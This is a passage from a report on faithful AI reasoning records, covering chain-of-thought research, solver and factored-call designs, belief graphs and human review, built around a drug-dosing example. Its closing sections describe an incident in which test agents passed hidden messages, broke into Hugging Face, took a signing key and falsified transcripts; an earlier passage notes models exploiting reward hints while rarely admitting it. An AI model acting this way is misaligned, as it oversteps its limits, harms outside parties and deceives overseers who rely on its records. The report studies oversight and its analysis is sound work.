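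Reasoning can also become unfaithful when nobody grades the reasoning text. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning in settings where exploiting a hint earned a reward. The models exploited the hints more, but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 study in which training on correct answers alone lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without hurting accuracy. However, Chen and colleagues also found that such training made reasoning models modestly more faithful at first, before the improvement levelled off.

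The obvious precaution is to keep the chain of thought (CoT) out of grading, so that the model gains nothing by making its reasoning look good. OpenAI writes in Astra's system card that it is "fairly confident that there are no significant direct CoT grading pressures". Outsiders often cannot verify such claims. Davies and Bearman left training pressure out of the five measures they want companies to disclose, partly for this reason and partly because companies guard the details of their training. The precaution was also not enough for Astra, whose controllability rose over the course of reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still investigating why, but is quite confident that changes in the model's design are not responsible.

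A protocol's record cannot have the same protection, because it exists for people to read, and developers will train models to write records that customers find clear and convincing. That makes it more valuable to leave the private chain of thought ungraded, so that an auditor can compare the two. If the private reasoning mentions last year's note and the record cites only the weight, the auditor has found a cause that the record omitted. Young's figures for private reasoning and visible answers suggest that such comparisons would often reveal discrepancies. The auditor would need access to the private text, as Davies and Bearman recommend for qualified third parties, but it would not have to go into the shared record.

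Rewarding consistency, as the second *Position* paper proposes, is safer than rewarding appearance. A model that cites the weight would be rewarded only if its answer changed when the weight did, so copying the note would fail once the note no longer matched the weight. The model could still learn to respond correctly only to the kinds of changes used in training. A hospital that tests a model by changing weights should therefore withhold some test cases from the supplier and also test changes to the kidney result and the guideline.

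## Making the answer depend on the record

Tests and rewards can make it more likely that a model's recorded reasons produced its answer, but they can't guarantee it. A designer can get closer to a guarantee by building the system so that the answer comes from the record. Last year's note could then affect the dose only by changing what goes into the record. Researchers have tried this with programs that a solver runs, with separate model calls that each receive only a few recorded inputs, and with stored graphs of beliefs. In all three, the model still makes some choices that the record doesn't explain, such as which of two weights to enter.

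### A program that computes the dose

In an ordinary chain of thought, the answer doesn't have to follow from the reasoning. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a man with 13 Lego sets who sells some at $15 each, buys eight games at $20 each and has $5 left. The model writes that he must have had $200, then answers that he has 0 sets left. Nothing in its reasoning leads to 0, and the right answer is 2.

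Their system divides the work. A language model translates the question into a program, with comments that state each subquestion, what it depends on and which text supports it. An ordinary interpreter then runs the program, and the output is the answer. The dosing case might look like this:

```
# 1. Is kidney function normal? (laboratory report)
kidney_normal = True
# 2. What does the patient weigh, in kg? (the clinician)
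weight = 80
# 3. How many mg per kg, if kidney function is normal? (guideline)
mg_per_kg = 5
# 4. What is the dose in mg? (depends on 1, 2 and 3)
dose = weight * mg_per_kg if kidney_normal else None
```

The program returns 400 mg. If the clinician changes 80 to 60 and reruns it, it returns 300 mg. The old note can't affect the result because no line of the program uses it. The software should rerun the stored program rather than have the model write a new one, since a second translation might differ from the first in other ways.

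Lyu and colleagues claim faithfulness only for the program's execution and say the translation stage is still opaque. The note can therefore influence what the model writes. In the crudest case, the model could end the program with "dose = 400" under a comment citing the weight. The main experiments did not require comments and code to agree, so such a program would run, although a trial run with a different weight would show that the dose doesn't change.

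A model that picks its premises to suit an answer is harder to catch. After the second weighing, the chart contains two weights, and a model biased towards 400 mg could enter the older one, 80 kg. The program would then calculate correctly from that figure. The record wouldn't show why the model chose it, but the clinician could see it and reject it. This improves on the copied note in the previous section, where the answer was wrong even though every recorded claim was true.

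For questions that need general knowledge, the model also supplies premises from its own parameters. To work out whether an apple would sink in water, it writes that an apple's density is about 0.75 grams per cubic centimetre, and the solver uses that figure whether or not it is right.

### When the formulas don't run

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) applies the same division of labour to logic problems. A language model translates the problem into formulas for one of four kinds of solver, the solver derives the result, and a last step restates it in ordinary language. If the solver reports an error, the model can revise its formulas. Pan and colleagues write that the reasoning is guaranteed to be faithful as long as the formulas represent the problem correctly.

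Some formulas never run, and for those the system falls back on ordinary chain of thought, which it was designed to replace. On puzzles from the US law school admission test, only 32.6 per cent of GPT-4's formulas ran at the first attempt, so about two-thirds of its answers came from chain of thought. A protocol that allows this fallback has to mark those answers, or readers will assume that a solver derived them.

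Revision raised the share of formulas the solver could run to 39.8 per cent, but the accuracy of the resulting answers fell from 60.0 to 58.8 per cent. A solver can detect a malformed formula, but not one that confuses "above" with "below", as one of GPT-4's did. Such mistranslations are common enough to need a separate check.

### What the solver did to accuracy

Requiring the answer to come from a solver made the early systems more accurate on most tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on six of the 15 tests in the two papers. The first three rows are from Lyu and colleagues, who used OpenAI's Codex, and the others are from Pan and colleagues, who used GPT-4.

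| Test | Chain of thought | With a solver |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 63.3 | 72.3 |
| Family relationships (CLUTRR) | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| General knowledge (StrategyQA) | 72.5 | 63.0 |
| Deductions about fictional characters (PrOntoQA) | 98.8 | 83.2 |
| Putting objects in order (LogicalDeduction) | 75.3 | 87.6 |
| Law school admission puzzles (AR-LSAT) | 35.1 | 43.0 |

The two losses have different causes. On PrOntoQA, all of GPT-4's formulas ran, so nearly all the wrong answers must come from formulas that misstated the problem. GPT-4 could solve these problems almost perfectly without translating them. On StrategyQA, the hard part is often remembering the right facts, which a solver can't help with. Codex also had to write Datalog, a logic language that is rare in its training text, and 29 per cent of the errors Lyu and colleagues examined were syntax errors. *Intermediate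 Languages Matter* (2025) argues that the choice of formal language affects performance, and protocol designers would do well to choose one the model already writes fluently.

The gains came from running the programs rather than just writing them. When Lyu and colleagues kept the program format but had Codex state the answer itself, its score on school mathematics fell by 50.8 points to 21.5 per cent, far below ordinary chain of thought. A correct answer can also come from a flawed program. Reviewers judged only 66.7 per cent of the programs behind correct StrategyQA answers to be fully correct. One program correctly linked Karachi to Alexander the Great's conquests but included the flawed question "Which countries are in Pakistan?"

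Codex and GPT-4 are several generations old. Current models make far fewer arithmetic mistakes, so a solver would probably improve accuracy less today. The main reason to use one in a protocol now is traceability.

More recent designs differ in whether anything outside the model computes the answer. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) still uses several kinds of solver, and pairs English sentences with their formal versions so a reader can compare them line by line. *Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Quasi-Symbolic Abstractions* (2025) instead prompts the model to define its variables, translate the question into symbols and solve the problem itself. The result may look like the dosing program, but the model could write out the whole derivation and still copy its answer of 400 mg from the note.

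*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) prompts the model to cite the exact facts or earlier steps behind each step, and warns that software will reject a response without a final conclusion line. Software can enforce that line, but the citations are still only the model's account of what it used.

### Small questions in separate calls

Many questions don't translate well into formulas. In 2018, Andreas Stuhlmüller of the research organisation Ought proposed the factored cognition hypothesis, that tasks can be split into small and mostly independent parts. If a different call to the model handles each part, and software controls what each call sees, the calls can stay in ordinary language and information can pass between them only as recorded text. The dosing case needs four calls:

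| Call | What it sees | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laboratory report | Kidney function is normal |
| 2 | List of weighings | 80 kg |
| 3 | Guideline | 5 mg per kg if kidney function is normal |
| 4 | The three answers above | 400 mg |

None of the calls receives last year's note. When the clinician corrects the weight, the software reruns only calls 2 and 4.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested a version in which the model also splits the question. It first lists subquestions, some of which refer to the answers to others. The software sends each subquestion that can stand alone to a fresh call. The model then fills the answers into the remaining subquestions, and the process repeats until the model signals that it has enough answers. A final call receives the original question with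 all the subquestions and answers. For example, to find out whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model asks when each formed, gets 1996 and 2004, and answers yes.

They compared this with ordinary chain of thought and with a version in which the model writes the same kind of subquestions and answers in a single call. They tested an early version of Claude on 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

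| | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one call | Subquestions, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Answers that change after someone corrupts a step | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |

As the middle column shows, writing subquestions in one call made the model rely much more on its written steps, but also made it more susceptible to the user's wrong suggestion. Only separate calls reduced that influence, because most of them did not include the suggestion. They did not help when all the worked examples in the prompt had "A" as the right answer, because that bias did not lower accuracy much with any of the three methods.

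The separation lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with chain of thought. Some subquestions made no sense without the surrounding context, and the model sometimes repeated an unanswerable question instead of rewording it.

The remaining loss of 9.2 points shows that the suggestion still influenced the model. The model saw it when splitting up the question and again in the final call, where it could disregard any recorded answers that didn't fit the suggestion. A hospital could prevent the second exposure by giving the final call only the recorded answers, or by replacing that call with a calculator. The first exposure is harder to prevent, because whoever splits up the task has to see all of it. A model that has read the note might ask "What dose did the patient take last year?", which a reviewer would notice, or fail to ask about allergies, which a reviewer could easily miss.

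The model's reasoning within a single call is still unconstrained. In call 3, it might apply a rule for another drug that it learned in training instead of the guideline. But a reviewer can check a call this small against one page of text, and can rerun it with a different page to see whether the answer changes.

Ought also argued for process supervision, which means judging a system by the steps it takes instead of only by its results. A supervisor who checks only the result would accept a copied dose of 400 mg as long as the patient weighs 80 kg, while one who checks each step would ask where the figure came from. Rewarding steps inside one chain of thought can teach a model to write good steps that it doesn't use, as the previous section described. Separate calls reduce that danger, because the text the supervisor grades is also the only information the next call receives about that step.

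### A graph of beliefs that a user can correct

The programs and subquestions above belong to one task. If the clinician corrects a general fact, such as the guideline's dosing rule, the correction should also apply to the next patient. This requires a store of claims that lasts from one question to the next.

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) built such a store for simple facts about animals and plants. It holds the model's true-or-false answers, its confidence in each, and rules the researchers supplied, such as "nothing is both a bird and a fish". When answers break a rule, a solver changes the combination of answers with the lowest total penalty, where the penalty for changing an answer is based on the model's confidence in it. The system can also give the model stored beliefs as context. On its own, the model answered that swallows have gills, but it answered correctly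 when given the fact that a swallow is not a fish.

Later systems had the model supply the links too. In Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark's *Entailer* (2022), one component generates premises that would imply an answer, and another checks whether the model rates each premise as true and the inference as valid. Users judged that over 70 per cent of the resulting chains clearly showed how the answer followed. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) combined this approach with a solver in a system called REFLEX. REFLEX prompts the model for reasons why each possible answer might be true, then for reasons supporting those reasons, and so on, and adds the negation of each statement. This produces a graph averaging more than 350 statements per question. The solver then looks for the way to make the graph consistent with the smallest total penalty.

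Suppose such a system holds four beliefs about the dose that conflict after the second weighing. The confidences are invented.

| Belief the solver could give up | Cost |
|---|---|
| The patient weighs 60 kg | 0.60 |
| The dose is 400 mg | 0.80 |
| The guideline says 5 mg per kg | 0.90 |
| The three statements above cannot all be true | 0.95 |

The smallest repair is to reject the new weight. If the model was confident in 400 mg only because it had read last year's note, it has relied on that note over the scale, and the graph doesn't show the note's influence. The graph does show that the system dropped 60 kg and kept 400 mg, so the clinician can object. If the clinician marks 60 kg as certain, the smallest repair is to give up 400 mg.

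The design guarantees that the final answer comes from the repaired graph. The 2023 paper explicitly makes no claim about how the language model inside the system reasons. Repairing the graph raised the share of applicable rules that the beliefs satisfied from 86–88 per cent to about 96 per cent, but changed accuracy by one percentage point or less on each of three tests. Consistency is therefore weak evidence of truth. In 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong, the two most common causes were a missing rule and a false belief that the solver failed to correct, each in about 30 per cent of cases. For example, REFLEX concluded that a person cannot survive the loss of a lung because the graph lacked the rule that one lung is enough.

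Performance improved more in the *BeliefBank* experiment, perhaps because the researchers had supplied the rules. By the end of the questions, the system's F1 score was 86.6 per cent, compared with 69.3 per cent for the same model alone. The solver also introduced new mistakes, such as inferring that a rat is a cat because rats have tails and catch mice.

There is little evidence that a user's corrections carry over to new questions. In a brief test, Kassner and colleagues had a person correct all the false beliefs in the store, about six on average, after the first tenth of the questions. By the end, F1 and consistency were each two points higher than the corrected beliefs alone could explain. They call the result preliminary. The 2023 paper left to future work both user corrections and keeping one graph across several questions.

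The dependency map of He and colleagues (2026), described in the section on retraction, is a more recent design of this kind. But in its logic tests, each correction applied to only one problem, and GPT-4o wrote the answers and could do so without using the claims the map supplied.

### Judgement that nobody can write down

All three designs assume that someone can write down what the answer depends on. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in 1966 that people know more than they can tell, and gave the example of recognising a face without being able to say how. Much of a clinician's skill may be like this. An experienced doctor can see that a patient is frail before they can list the signs, and a list written afterwards may be as unfaithful as a model's account of its own reasoning.

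The experiments partly support this objection. Accuracy fell when separate calls lost the context of the question, and when Codex had to put general knowledge into Datalog. Pan and colleagues concede that not every problem fits easily into first-order logic, and that common sense remains a challenge because its rules are complex and ambiguous. Work on this challenge continues, for instance in *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (2026).

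The best reply is that a protocol needs to record only the steps that matter to the decision, and can leave the judgement behind a step unexplained. Suppose the clinician thinks the 80 kg patient looks frail and cuts the dose by a quarter. The program gets one more premise, "the patient is frail", with the clinician as its source, and one more step, which multiplies the dose by 0.75 to give 300 mg. If the second weighing gives 60 kg, the program returns 225 mg. If a colleague then examines the patient and disagrees about the frailty, it returns 300 mg.

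If the clinician had typed only 300 mg, the second weighing would have seemed to confirm it, since 5 × 60 is also 300. Nobody would have noticed that the reduction for frailty had disappeared. Recording one unexplained judgement takes the clinician a few seconds and prevents this error.

The reply works well for doses, refunds and permissions, where a judgement feeds into a calculation or a rule. It is much weaker for a radiologist who sees a tumour on a scan. That judgement is almost the whole decision, and a record with the single premise "this is a tumour" gives a reviewer nothing to trace. Splitting the judgement into questions about edges and density might help, or might only produce reasons the radiologist didn't use. A hospital would learn more from checking how often that radiologist's past readings proved right.

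Someone also has to decide in advance which steps matter. The dosing program includes a question about kidneys because the guideline does, but it has none about allergies, so it will always return a dose for an allergic patient. A clinician working without the program might have remembered to ask about allergies.

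## Whether people will write and read the record

To record that a patient looks frail, a clinician has to stop, enter frailty as a separate premise and link it to the dose. Every design so far depends on people doing this kind of work and on someone reading the result. If each claim takes 15 seconds to type and link, the six claims in the dosing table take a minute and a half, and a clinician who sees 30 such patients a day spends 45 minutes on records. Software designers have asked people to structure their reasoning this way since at least 1970, and most people have not done it.

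### Issues, positions and arguments

That year, Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel described issue-based information systems, or IBIS, for planning problems on which people disagree. Participants break a discussion into questions, called issues; positions that answer them; and arguments for or against each position. In the dosing case, the issue is which dose to give, the positions are 400 mg and 300 mg, and each weighing is an argument for one of them. In 1988, Jeff Conklin and Michael Begeman presented gIBIS, a hypertext program based on the scheme. Argument maps are similar, with claims in boxes and arrows showing which claims support or attack others.

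None of these became a normal way to hold a discussion at work. Argument mapping has done better in teaching, where the point is to work out an argument's structure. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which rebuilding arguments from Toulmin's parts measurably improved critical thinking.

In *Formality Considered Harmful*, Shipman and Marshall (1999) drew on their experience of designing interactive systems and working with their users. They traced several unexpected difficulties to users being unwilling or unable to make structure, content or procedures explicit. People rejected the required forms or found ways around them.

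One reason is that people may have to label a thought before they have worked it out. Suppose the clinician types "400 seems high". An IBIS program requires them to label this as an argument against 400 mg, a new issue about the weight, or support for another position. But the clinician may feel only a vague unease, and may have to look at the patient again to find out what it is about. If they pick a label just to get past the form, later readers will take it for a considered judgement. The other reason is that a form leaves out tacit knowledge, such as the experienced eye for frailty.

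Jonathan Grudin gave an economic reason in a 1988 paper on failed group software, which Shipman and Marshall cite: the people who do the extra work are often not the ones who benefit. The clinician spends 45 minutes a day on the record, and the benefit goes to an investigator who uses it to trace a mistake a year later. PEIRS, the laboratory system from the section on messages, largely avoided both problems. The pathologist made a correction only after seeing a wrong conclusion, and got better conclusions from then on.

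Shipman and Marshall accept that every computer system needs some formal structure, but they ask designers to match the amount to what users are trying to do. One of their remedies is incremental formalization, in which people write freely at first and add structure later with help from the software. The clinician could type an ordinary note, and the program would prompt for the weight as a separate claim only when it had to calculate a dose, and for frailty only if a colleague disagreed.

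### Structure supplied by a model

Software could do little with ordinary prose in 1999, but language models can now do much of the structuring. PaperTrail uses a language model to break research papers into claims. When Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested it on texts in which people had marked the claims, it found 88 per cent of them. Only 63 per cent of the claims it extracted matched a marked one, but most of the rest were also valid, because it often split one marked claim into several.

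That would remove most of the typing. But people state their claims less explicitly in conversation than in scientific writing. The Interpreter from He and colleagues was least reliable at the turns where the engineers changed their minds.

Letting a model draft entries also creates a new risk, because people may approve entries that leave out their doubts. Suppose the clinician types "80 kg on paper, so say 400 for now". The model proposes two entries, "The patient weighs 80 kg" and "The dose is 400 mg", and asks for approval. Both look familiar, so the clinician clicks "approve". The entries omit "on paper" and "for now", which expressed doubt about the weight and the dose. The clinician now has to defend two commitments they never quite made. In TRACE, the approval would also change the mark to "elicited", which would hide the model's role.

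A protocol can reduce this risk by keeping the clinician's sentence next to the entries. It can also replace the approval button with a question that needs an answer, such as "Has anyone weighed the patient today?" Answering takes longer than clicking, so the software should ask such questions only about claims that would change the decision.

### What users do now

Most people who use chatbots have no record to read. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of conversations. In 368,644 of them, the user was replying to an answer that could be checked. Of these answers, 31.9 per cent appealed to research, reports, experts or similar authorities, but only 1.33 per cent contained a web address. Users asked for support or disputed the answer 28.7 per cent of the time.

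That is more scrutiny than one might expect, but people chose to share or donate these conversations, and a language model classified the replies. The logs don't show whether anyone opened a source. The figure also includes users who asked the chatbot something like "Are you sure?" The reply to that question adds no independent evidence because it comes from the same system that made the claim.

### Whether explanations help people find errors

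In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most of them to solve, and half of the AI answers were wrong. Each group of 25 saw a different kind of explanation, and participants earned a bonus for every answer they judged correctly.

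| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures fit this for one-sided arguments, though these raised the acceptance of wrong answers by only about four points. But people who saw the full chain of thought accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and they scored as well overall as the group that saw arguments for and against. Seeing both sides lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by seven points, but each group judged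 only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of that size could easily be chance.

Participants were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. When they rated a chain of thought as helpful, they accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers and judged 55.8 per cent correctly, compared with 66.7 per cent judged correctly when they rated it as unhelpful. A supplier that chooses a record format by asking customers what they find helpful may therefore choose the more persuasive one.

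Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested which errors people notice. They showed each of 800 participants one AI explanation of a moral judgement about an image and a short text, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. Participants flagged 69.0 per cent of explanations with a contradiction and 66.3 per cent of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4 per cent of those with a missing step. They also flagged 15.5 per cent of explanations that had no error. Compared with neutral wording, confident wording lowered the odds that participants flagged an explanation by about 40 per cent, but had little effect on agreement or trust.

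Missing steps were also the most common error in reasoning that the researchers had not altered. This is a problem for the approval button, because a model can also leave things out when it structures a clinician's sentence. But the clinician knows what the sentence was meant to say, an advantage Park's participants did not have.

### Graphs and evidence panels

The layout of the reasoning affects how people check it. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, had 125 students check explanations of school arithmetic problems in one of four formats. In the three interactive formats, colours marked each quantity wherever it appeared, and students could move through the steps at their own pace.

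| Format | Judged correctly | Found the faulty step | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text in separate steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Lines of code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Nine of every ten explanations were wrong, so a student who rejected every explanation would have scored 90 per cent in the first column, more than any group did. The second column is better evidence, because a student could not find the faulty step just by being suspicious. In that column, the graph beat plain text by 19 points. The differences in time were not significant. A protocol's record already contains something close to a graph of steps, so a hospital could draw one without collecting more information. Unlike a clinician using the dosing program, Zhou's students could not correct a step and watch the answer change.

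Showing people sources may work better than showing them reasons. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. PaperTrail goes further and matches each claim in an answer to evidence in the source papers, marking claims that have none. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had 26 NASA researchers edit AI-written drafts, once with PaperTrail and once with ordinary citations. With PaperTrail, the researchers' trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale.

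The researchers did not edit more as a result. On a scale where 1 means an unchanged draft, their final texts scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary citations. They also rated PaperTrail as less usable. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning the new display in the time available may have distracted participants from editing. The score counts changed words rather than corrected mistakes, so deleting one false sentence would barely change it. The study therefore can't rule out that PaperTrail improved the texts.

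### How much one person can read

Zhou's students took about a minute for four to seven steps, or roughly ten seconds a step. At that speed, the six-claim dosing record takes a minute to check, but an agent's session with 300 entries takes 50 minutes. Suppose a reviewer has only five minutes and reads 30 entries at random, and exactly one of the 300 is faulty. The chance of catching it is the share of entries read multiplied by the chance of recognising the fault on reading it:

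0.10 × 0.66 = 0.066

Zhou's students found the faulty step in plain text at a rate of 0.66, and Park's participants flagged invented details at almost exactly the same rate. Park's figure of 0.39 is a more realistic rate for noticing a missing step.

| Share read | Time | Catches a visible fault | Catches a missing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 minutes | 7% | 4% |
| 50% | 25 minutes | 33% | 20% |
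| 100% | 50 minutes | 66% | 39% |

These figures are probably too high. Participants in both experiments were looking for errors, most of the explanations contained one, and nobody had to read 300 entries in a row.

Random sampling works better for recurring faults. If a model makes the same visible mistake once in each of ten such sessions, a reviewer who reads a tenth of each has a 1 − 0.934¹⁰ chance of catching it at least once, or about 49 per cent. Sampling can therefore help reveal a model's recurring mistakes, but too late to help most of the ten patients.

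The reviewer can choose what to read much better by starting from "Give 400 mg" and following the record's links back to the entries it depends on. If there are 12 of them, reading them all takes two minutes, and the chance of catching a visible fault among them is again 66 per cent. The reviewer would still miss anything the model should have used but didn't, such as an allergy in the chart. Reading a few random entries from the rest of the record would give the reviewer a small chance of noticing it.

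### Summaries and machine readers

A ten-sentence summary of the 300 entries takes less than two minutes to read. But the reader has to trust that its writer, usually another language model, kept the entry that matters. A protocol can treat each sentence of the summary as a claim and link it to the entries it summarises, so that a doubtful reader can open them. The links don't show the reader what the summary leaves out, and omissions are again the kind of error people are worst at noticing.

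A language model can read all 300 entries. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) estimates the cost of checking everything a person reads. It assumes five model calls of 1,000 tokens for each sentence, a number of tokens it calls probably excessive. Checking an hour's reading would use three million tokens and cost at least a dollar, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars, at the prices of the time. Checking the 300 entries would cost about half as much. A hospital might well pay that when a risky drug is involved, but it would be unlikely to pay it for every conversation.

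Machine readers share some of the weaknesses of human readers. The models that Park and colleagues tested detected invented details and contradictions with high accuracy but were far less reliable at detecting missing steps. Suppose a clinician and a model each notice 40 per cent of missing steps. Together they would catch 64 per cent (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) if their misses were independent, but only 40 per cent if they always missed the same steps. Park's results show that people and models both have trouble noticing missing steps, but not how often they miss the same ones.

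*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes ReasonDiag, a system that checks each step of a chain of thought using outside facts and formal logic, then graphs the steps to show how an error spreads to later ones. It leaves the user to work out the cause. The evaluation covers mathematics, logic and information retrieval, and the system's value for something like a legal argument is unknown. A hurried reader of such a display will look at the marked steps first, so a fault that the software missed may get less attention than if the reader had checked a random sample of steps.

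When software reviews a record, its verdict is another claim, so the record should show where the verdict came from, including the model and version. A hospital could test its review process by inserting known errors into copies of old records and counting how many the software and the staff find. The test would also give the staff practice at reviewing. Marchal and colleagues warn that relying on AI agents could erode people's skills and make human review of AI work obsolete.

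### Sharing the work

A patient's weight matters to a few people, but thousands rely on the guideline's dosing rule. Suppose the evidence behind the guideline also fills 300 entries, and 1,000 readers each spend half a minute checking three at random. If one entry has a visible fault, each reader has a 0.66 per cent chance of catching it, but the chance that at least one reader catches it is over 99 per cent. This assumes that readers miss faults independently and report what they find where others will see it.

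A 2026 proposal for a "full epistemic stack" would provide shared tools for this. One layer would collect observations and record who made them. Another would link claims to their evidence and to the objections and replies in the wider debate. A third would let readers or their software decide what to trust by their own standards. Language models would do most of the clerical work, and anyone could reuse a trace that someone else had made. Forethought sketches a similar system that follows citations back to the original data and detects sources that cite each other in a circle.

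According to the proposal, few people are likely to use these layers directly. However, it argues that writers would be more honest if they knew that any reader, or any reader's AI assistant, could easily trace a claim. The effort of reading the record would then matter less, but this works only if the tools are already common. The proposal refers to a long list of earlier projects that were too ambitious and achieved few of their aims, and it describes distribution and uptake as plausibly the biggest challenge. Forethought likewise expects that a related tool, which adds context to misleading web pages, will be limited more by adoption and trust than by the technology.

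Starting is hard partly because the first hospitals to join would do the writing and get little in return. With ten readers instead of 1,000, the chance of catching the fault in the guideline falls to about 6 per cent. For another of its tools, Forethought suggests starting with people for whom errors are especially serious, such as peer reviewers and fact-checkers. In a hospital, the natural first users would be pharmacists, who already check prescriptions and would save time from the first day if each prescription included the reasons for the dose.

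## Who enforces the record, and what the law requires

Pharmacists might keep a record because it saves them time. A busy clinician benefits less, and a model doesn't benefit at all, so a hospital that wants complete records has to require them. It can refuse to release a drug until the record exists, store copies with someone who has no reason to change them, or audit the records later. From December 2027, European law will require logs for some AI systems, but not the reasoning behind their outputs.

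### A gate on the drug cabinet

Chang and Chang require a TRACE record for every durable state change. They compare this rule to a write-ahead log, in which a database records each change before making it. The log lets the database recover after a crash, but it doesn't make the data true. Similarly, they say that a record doesn't make the model more correct. They claim that TRACE explains a gate's decisions better, but they don't claim that it improves the gate.

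Suppose a hospital puts such a gate on its drug cabinet, which opens only if an order passes four checks.

| Check | What it stops |
|---|---|
| Every required claim has an entry | An order for 400 mg with no kidney result |
| Every claim behind the order still stands | An order based on 80 kg after the clinician withdrew that weight |
| The dose matches the rule and the recorded weight | A dose copied from an old note after the weight has changed |
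| A named clinician signed this version | An order that the model altered after approval |

The first order, 400 mg for an 80 kg patient, passes. After the clinician corrects the weight to 60 kg, the cabinet stays shut until the record supports a 300 mg dose and the clinician signs again.

A wrong weight from a faulty scale passes all four checks. If the patient weighs 60 kg and the scale reads 80, the record is complete, the arithmetic is right, and the cabinet releases a third too much. The hospital could add a fifth check that compares the weight with the one from the last visit and asks for a second weighing if they differ by more than 10 per cent. That would also stop orders for patients whose weight has changed. In an invented example, if 10 of every 1,000 orders rest on a wrong weight, and the check stops 8 of those and 5 per cent of the rest, staff will face about 58 blocked orders,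 of which 50 were fine. People who see that many false alarms start looking for ways to bypass the check.

They also need a legitimate override for emergencies and for days when the record system is down. When an override requires a name and a reason, the gate logs that order instead of blocking it. The hospital should count the overrides, because if a third of orders use them, the gate is not controlling very much.

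### Channels the gate does not cover

The cabinet controls only the drugs inside it. If the model can also send messages to the ward, it might write "give 400 mg" to a nurse, who takes the drug from an emergency trolley. The gate never runs, and the record shows an order still waiting for approval. Putting a check on the trolley would help, but someone has to anticipate that route first.

It is hard to anticipate every way agents can share information, as OpenAI found in July 2026. It was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to isolate from one another and from the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them exchanged messages through an internal service they used for installing software. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company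 that hosts AI models and datasets. A rule like TRACE's, applied only to each agent's own memory, would have missed these messages, which served as a shared memory outside all of the agents and remained there when a reset returned an agent to an earlier state.

In OpenAI's coding product, Codex, a second model can review actions that need special permissions before they run. OpenAI reported in August that, in preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. But the reviewer was not in the research environment where the agents were working. OpenAI now wants several independent controls for each security goal, on the assumption that any one may fail.

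### Signatures and outside copies

Anyone who approves an order can sign it digitally. The signer's software combines the text with a secret key to produce a code, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. If the clinician signs 300 mg, the hospital can't later claim that the clinician approved 400 mg. The signature does not show that 300 mg is right, and it loses its value if someone else gets the secret key. OpenAI reports that agents obtained one of its signing keys during the incident.

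A copy held by someone else protects a record from later changes, but not from entries that were false from the start. The July agents assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks, so many of them looked for ways to alter the transcripts. Some edited or deleted log files they could reach, but correctly concluded that these were not the copies that counted. Others made the transcript show one action while they ran a different one. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7 per cent. All the cases it found were small, obvious trials, but the false entries had reached the copies that OpenAI kept.

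### Tracing the July incident

The incident is a hard test of whether investigators can reconstruct events from logs. The dates below come from the two reports and cover the warnings and the investigation.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an earlier ExploitGym run and its message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have compromised the shared service, and take it offline |
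| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up the main message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by an unknown attacker |
| 19–20 July | After a new alert, OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 29 July–16 August | Outside researchers spend six days at OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

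It took nine days from the first break-in to establish whose agents were responsible, and another 37 to publish an explanation. OpenAI had preserved files containing Hugging Face login credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The identification depended on comparing the logs each company had kept, although neither had planned to act as the other's independent record keeper.

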